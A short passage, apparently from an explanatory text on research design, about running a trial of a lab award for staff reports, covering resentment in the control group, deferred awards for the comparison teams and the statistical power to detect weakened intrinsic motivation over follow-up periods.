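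Teams without the award will probably hear about it, and some may report less out of annoyance, which would make the award look more effective than it is. The lab could reduce this problem by promising those teams the same award after the follow-up period ends. They can't receive it sooner because the comparison needs teams that have never had it.

The follow-up should last at least as long as the award. Suppose the award permanently weakened people's own motive by 30%, as in the earlier example of the engineer. Teams that had the award would file about 84 reports in the six months after it ended, compared with 120 from the others. If we ignore differences between teams, the trial would have about a 70% chance of detecting that loss over six months, but slightly more than a 40% chance if the lab stopped counting after three.
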